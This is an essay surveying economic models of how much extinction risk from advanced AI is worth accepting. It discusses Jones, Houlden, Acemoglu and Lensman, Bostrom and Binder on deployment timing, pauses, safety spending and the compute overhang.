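| γ | Consumption when the AI stops | Years of running it | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
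| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 times | 8.1 | 8% |
| 2 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2% |

The row for 1.5 applies Jones's formula to the value that *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) gives for real people. If that value is right, the answer is much closer to the cautious cases than to the 40-year case.

The size of the yearly risk matters just as much. At δ = 2 percent, g ÷ δ is 5, below 6, so society should never switch the AI on, whatever γ is. With 10 percent growth, the break-even risk is about 1.7 percent a year. Jones made up both values of δ for illustration, and nobody can measure the real risk well enough to tell 1 percent from 2.

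Growth of 10 percent is also an optimistic assumption. In a talk summarised by Princeton Bendheim Center for Finance (2023), Jones pointed out that electricity, the internet and semiconductors never pushed growth above about 2 percent. If AI added 2.5 percentage points to annual growth, roughly what Moll and Imas consider reasonable, the break-even risk would fall to about 0.4 percent a year.

Rich people should accept less risk than poor people for the same growth. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a v of 2.5 and should accept a yearly risk of up to 4 percent for 10 percent growth. Someone who consumes twice the average has a v of 13 and should refuse anything above 0.8 percent. By this reasoning, most of the people building AI should be unusually cautious, because they are in the second group.

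### When AI also lengthens lives

Jones's second model adds medicine. Society now makes a single decision, either to use AI permanently, at a one-time risk of extinction, or never to use it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, for a life expectancy of 100. With AI, consumption grows by 10 percent a year or becomes infinite at once (a "singularity"), and the death rate may fall by half, for a life expectancy of 200. The highest risk worth taking is then:

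| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because well-being has an upper limit and Americans are already close to it. But when γ is 1 or less, infinite wealth justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that result unappealing, and it is a good reason to distrust the logarithmic case (γ = 1).

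Longer lives change the answer so much because they have no such ceiling. In the model, each future year counts for 2 percent less than the year before, 1 percent because of impatience (net of births) and 1 percent because of deaths. Years that shrink in value by 2 percent a year add up to 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50 years. If AI halves the death rate, they shrink by 1.5 percent a year and add up to about 67. Ignoring consumption entirely, society breaks even when

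(1 − risk) × 67 = 50

which gives a risk of 25 percent. Most of the 27 to 30 percent in the table therefore comes from medicine, and growth adds only a few points.

This comparison is too favourable to AI, because medicine never improves in its scenario without AI. Suppose ordinary research would also halve the death rate, but 30 years later than AI would. The future without AI would then add up to about 59 years instead of 50, and the extinction risk worth accepting for longer lives alone would fall from 25 percent to about 11 percent.

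The result also depends on how one values a larger population. Births stay constant in the model, so a lower death rate means more people, and Jones adds up everyone's well-being. When harsimony tried other methods, the acceptable risks fell between 8 and 52 percent. In Stanford GSB Insights' *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?* (2024), Jones cautions against treating the results as predictions or prescriptions. They are more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for setting a limit.

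### Waiting for a safer AI

Neither model includes the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, added that option, along with ordinary economic growth when the AI is off. With nearly logarithmic utility, the ordinary growth alone cuts the best running time from 37 years to 15, because people still get richer after they switch the AI off.

Houlden then considered a six-month pause before running an AI that brings 30 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. If the pause lowers that risk to 0.95 or 0.9 percent, the result ranges from a loss of about 0.4 percent of the value of the future to a gain of 3.3 percent. The pause is worthwhile only if extra money keeps its value well and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction in risk. Otherwise, the loss from delaying such fast growth outweighs the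 added safety.

For pauses of any length, Houlden assumed that the yearly risk falls by about 10 or 20 percent for each year of waiting. The original results included pauses of five and 13 years in favourable cases. In August 2025 Houlden reported that the code had sometimes returned a pause length that was better than slightly shorter or longer ones but not the best overall. With the corrected code, a pause is worthwhile in more cases, so the original results seem to have understated the case for pausing.

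Waiting can also reveal whether the danger is real. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) modelled how fast each industry should adopt a technology that might have disastrous uses. In their example, there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster will happen, and if it does, it comes after 20 years on average. Half of the industries then using the technology can't give it up, and the damage is one to five times what they produce.

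Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one is coming, from 20 percent at the start to about 8 percent after 20 years and about 3 percent after 40. The best policy is therefore to adopt the new technology first in the industries where a disaster would do the least damage, and to add the others as confidence grows. If the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years.

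If the new technology grows faster, at 3.8 percent, adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth calls for slower adoption in the model because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and because more of its benefits then lie far in the future, where a short delay hardly affects them. The result reverses in industries where the damage would be smaller than the output.

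Companies that bear only part of the damage from a technology will adopt it too early. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use in each industry according to the harm it could do to others, or keeping it out of the most dangerous industries until the risk looks low. Such rules also have drawbacks. Gans (2024), who also studies how fast to adopt AI, cites a finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 percent after a potential extension of product liability.

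The 40-to-60-year schedule depends heavily on the assumption that people learn about the danger equally fast whether or not they use the technology. If they learn mostly by using it, they will learn little by waiting, and a trial in a few industries would be better.

### Paying for safety

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP when faced with a death rate of about 0.3 percent. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person.

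The best amount to spend on safety depends on how well the spending works. In the model's main case, the extinction risk is 1 percent over ten years, safety work could eliminate at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. For the United States that is almost $5 trillion a year, and hardly anyone would know how to spend that much on AI safety.

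Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, and it was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the simulations. But in a third of them it was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. In the main case, no spending is worthwhile if the risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent.

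A slowdown is another way to pay for safety, through lost output instead of taxes. A one-year halt to new frontier models would cost $80 billion to $800 billion, or 0.3 to 2.6 percent of US GDP, which is less than Americans gave up during Covid-19. As with other safety spending, whether a halt is worth the cost depends on how much risk it eliminates.

### Bostrom on when to launch

The largest benefit claimed for superintelligence is an end to ageing. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. The average living person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years, so building it would lengthen the average life unless the chance of extinction exceeded 97 percent. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the limit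 would be 33 percent.

Most people would not take a 97 percent chance of death for a 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years, and Bostrom goes on to models in which people can wait and later years count for less. The simplest timing model gives these best delays:

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
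| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and falls at a moderate rate. If it falls quickly, a short delay is enough, and if it barely falls, people die during the wait for little gain in safety. With a 3 percent discount rate, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives somewhat longer delays. For example, if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the delay is 11.3 years instead of 9.4.

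Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can study the real system and get its help. The best time to pause would then be between building the system and releasing it widely, and the pause would often last a few months or years. His slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A leading company could pause by itself by using up its lead over competitors, but Bostrom notes that current leads are only a few months. A government ban could last longer, though it might exempt the military and so move the research there, or become permanent because nobody wants to be responsible for ending it.

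The mathematician Olle Häggström read Bostrom's paper as a case for rushing ahead, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. His reading is partly fair, because some of Bostrom's models favour reaching AGI sooner than it would otherwise arrive. But Bostrom also recommends a pause before release and warns that his results don't settle any particular policy.

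A more serious problem is that the delays are short only if nothing but AI cures ageing. Bostrom acknowledges that if people expected ordinary medicine to slow age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, waiting 50 years for safer AI might be reasonable. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is.

### The weight of future generations

Bostrom counts only people who are alive now and leaves future generations for another paper. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* should have stated this assumption earlier, although its subtitle is "Mundane Considerations for Existing People". Governments usually give little weight to people born centuries from now, or even to living foreigners, so Bostrom's standard is broader than the one most voters apply.

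If future people count, extinction is far worse and delay matters far less. Living people would lose their chance of rescue during a year's wait, but later generations would still get the benefits. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the risk from launching AI against the risk of other catastrophes in the meantime. The best time to launch is when another year of safety work would raise the chance of survival by no more than those other dangers would lower it. If the other dangers amount to 0.1 percent a year and the AI risk is 20 percent, waiting is worthwhile as long as each year lowers the AI risk by more than 0.08 percentage points.

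Jones's second model gives a less tidy answer. When AI brings wealth but not longer lives, the acceptable risk falls toward zero as the future gets more weight, because even infinite wealth can't make up for losing an endless future. When AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk goes up instead, to about 91 percent in the singularity case with γ = 2 or 3. This is because Jones sets the rate at which future years shrink in value to 0.55 percent without AI and 0.05 percent with it. The future with AI is therefore 11 times as large, and

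1 − 1/11 ≈ 91 percent

When a rate is so close to zero, small changes in it greatly change the ratio. At 0.6 and 0.1 percent the answer would be 83 percent. A rate that low also requires that nobody ever finds another way to lengthen lives, which is hard to believe over the thousands of years that the calculation covers when rates are so low.

Jones also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Many people would disagree, because in the second case the survivors can have descendants, and Jones acknowledges that this could justify more caution.

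People can support spending on safety without settling any of this. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that the case from future generations implies that governments should prevent extinction even if people alive today must make extreme sacrifices, which voters won't accept. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes. Jones's figures support this, since the 15.8 percent of GDP counts only living people. Adding one future generation raises it to 29.5 percent.

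### Removing risk and postponing it

In Bostrom's models, if AI risk never falls, the best choice is either to launch now or never to launch, because people who wait five years face the same decision again with the same odds. A temporary slowdown is therefore worthwhile only if it reduces the risk.

Postponing AI has some value, because delaying a 20 percent chance of extinction by five years gives each person an expected extra year of life. But if that gain is worth more than what AI offers, it will still be worth more in five years, and society should ban the technology permanently. Postponement is worth almost nothing to anyone who cares mainly about future generations, since humanity loses nearly the same future whether it dies out in 2030 or 2035.

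The amount of extinction risk a year's delay must remove to be justified depends on the benefits lost by waiting. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so removing one percentage point of extinction risk is worth $34 trillion. The last row of the table instead uses Bostrom's simplest timing model, in which about 2.5 percent of people die during a year of waiting, and 80 percent of those people would have survived a launch.

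| What a one-year delay gives up | Extinction risk it must remove |
|---|---|
| $80 billion, the low cost of halting new frontier models | 0.002 percentage points |
| $800 billion, the high cost | 0.02 points |
| $8 trillion, from delaying all AI in Anthropic's extreme scenario | 0.24 points |
| A year of a world without ageing, at a starting risk of 20% | 1.9 points |

A delay needs to remove very little risk to be worthwhile if superintelligence would bring only conventional benefits, but a lot if it would end ageing. People who agree about the danger may still disagree about a pause because they disagree about whether superintelligence would soon cure ageing.

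The progress researchers make during a pause matters as much as the pause's length. Suppose the starting risk is 20 percent and a pause lasts five years. If safety work reduces the remaining risk by 10 percent a year, it falls to about 12 percent. If researchers can't make much progress without more advanced models to study, and the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, it is still about 19 percent when the pause ends.

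### The overhang argument

A pause might even add risk if progress builds up during the pause and arrives all at once when it ends. Suppose a government bans large training runs for five years but allows research on chips and algorithms. If chips keep improving 1.3-fold a year and algorithms threefold, a given budget will buy about 900 times as much effective computing by the end of the ban. Companies could then jump several generations of models in a few months. Bostrom warns that this could be more dangerous than steady progress, partly because people would have had no chance to get used to the weaker models in between.

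Supporters of a pause can reply that the backlog would be smaller than this, since a ban on large training runs would also slow algorithmic progress. Companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them to train larger models, though they would still need many to serve customers.

A government could also restrict the research itself, as MIRI's draft treaty would. If only chips improved during the five years, the backlog would be about fourfold instead of 900-fold. The overhang argument is therefore strongest against a halt to training alone. A broader ban leaves a smaller backlog than a training halt, but it gives up more benefits and needs more surveillance.

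Another answer is to end the pause in steps. If regulators let effective computing rise tenfold a year, a 900-fold backlog would take about three years to clear, with time to test the models at each step. This works only if the pause ends as planned. If a treaty collapses or a new government repeals the law, nobody will be able to enforce the steps.

Even a sudden jump would probably leave AI no more capable than it would have been without the pause, and safety researchers would have had five extra years. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much they can learn from today's models. If they need to watch each new generation in use to find out what goes wrong, the jump would deprive them of that experience.
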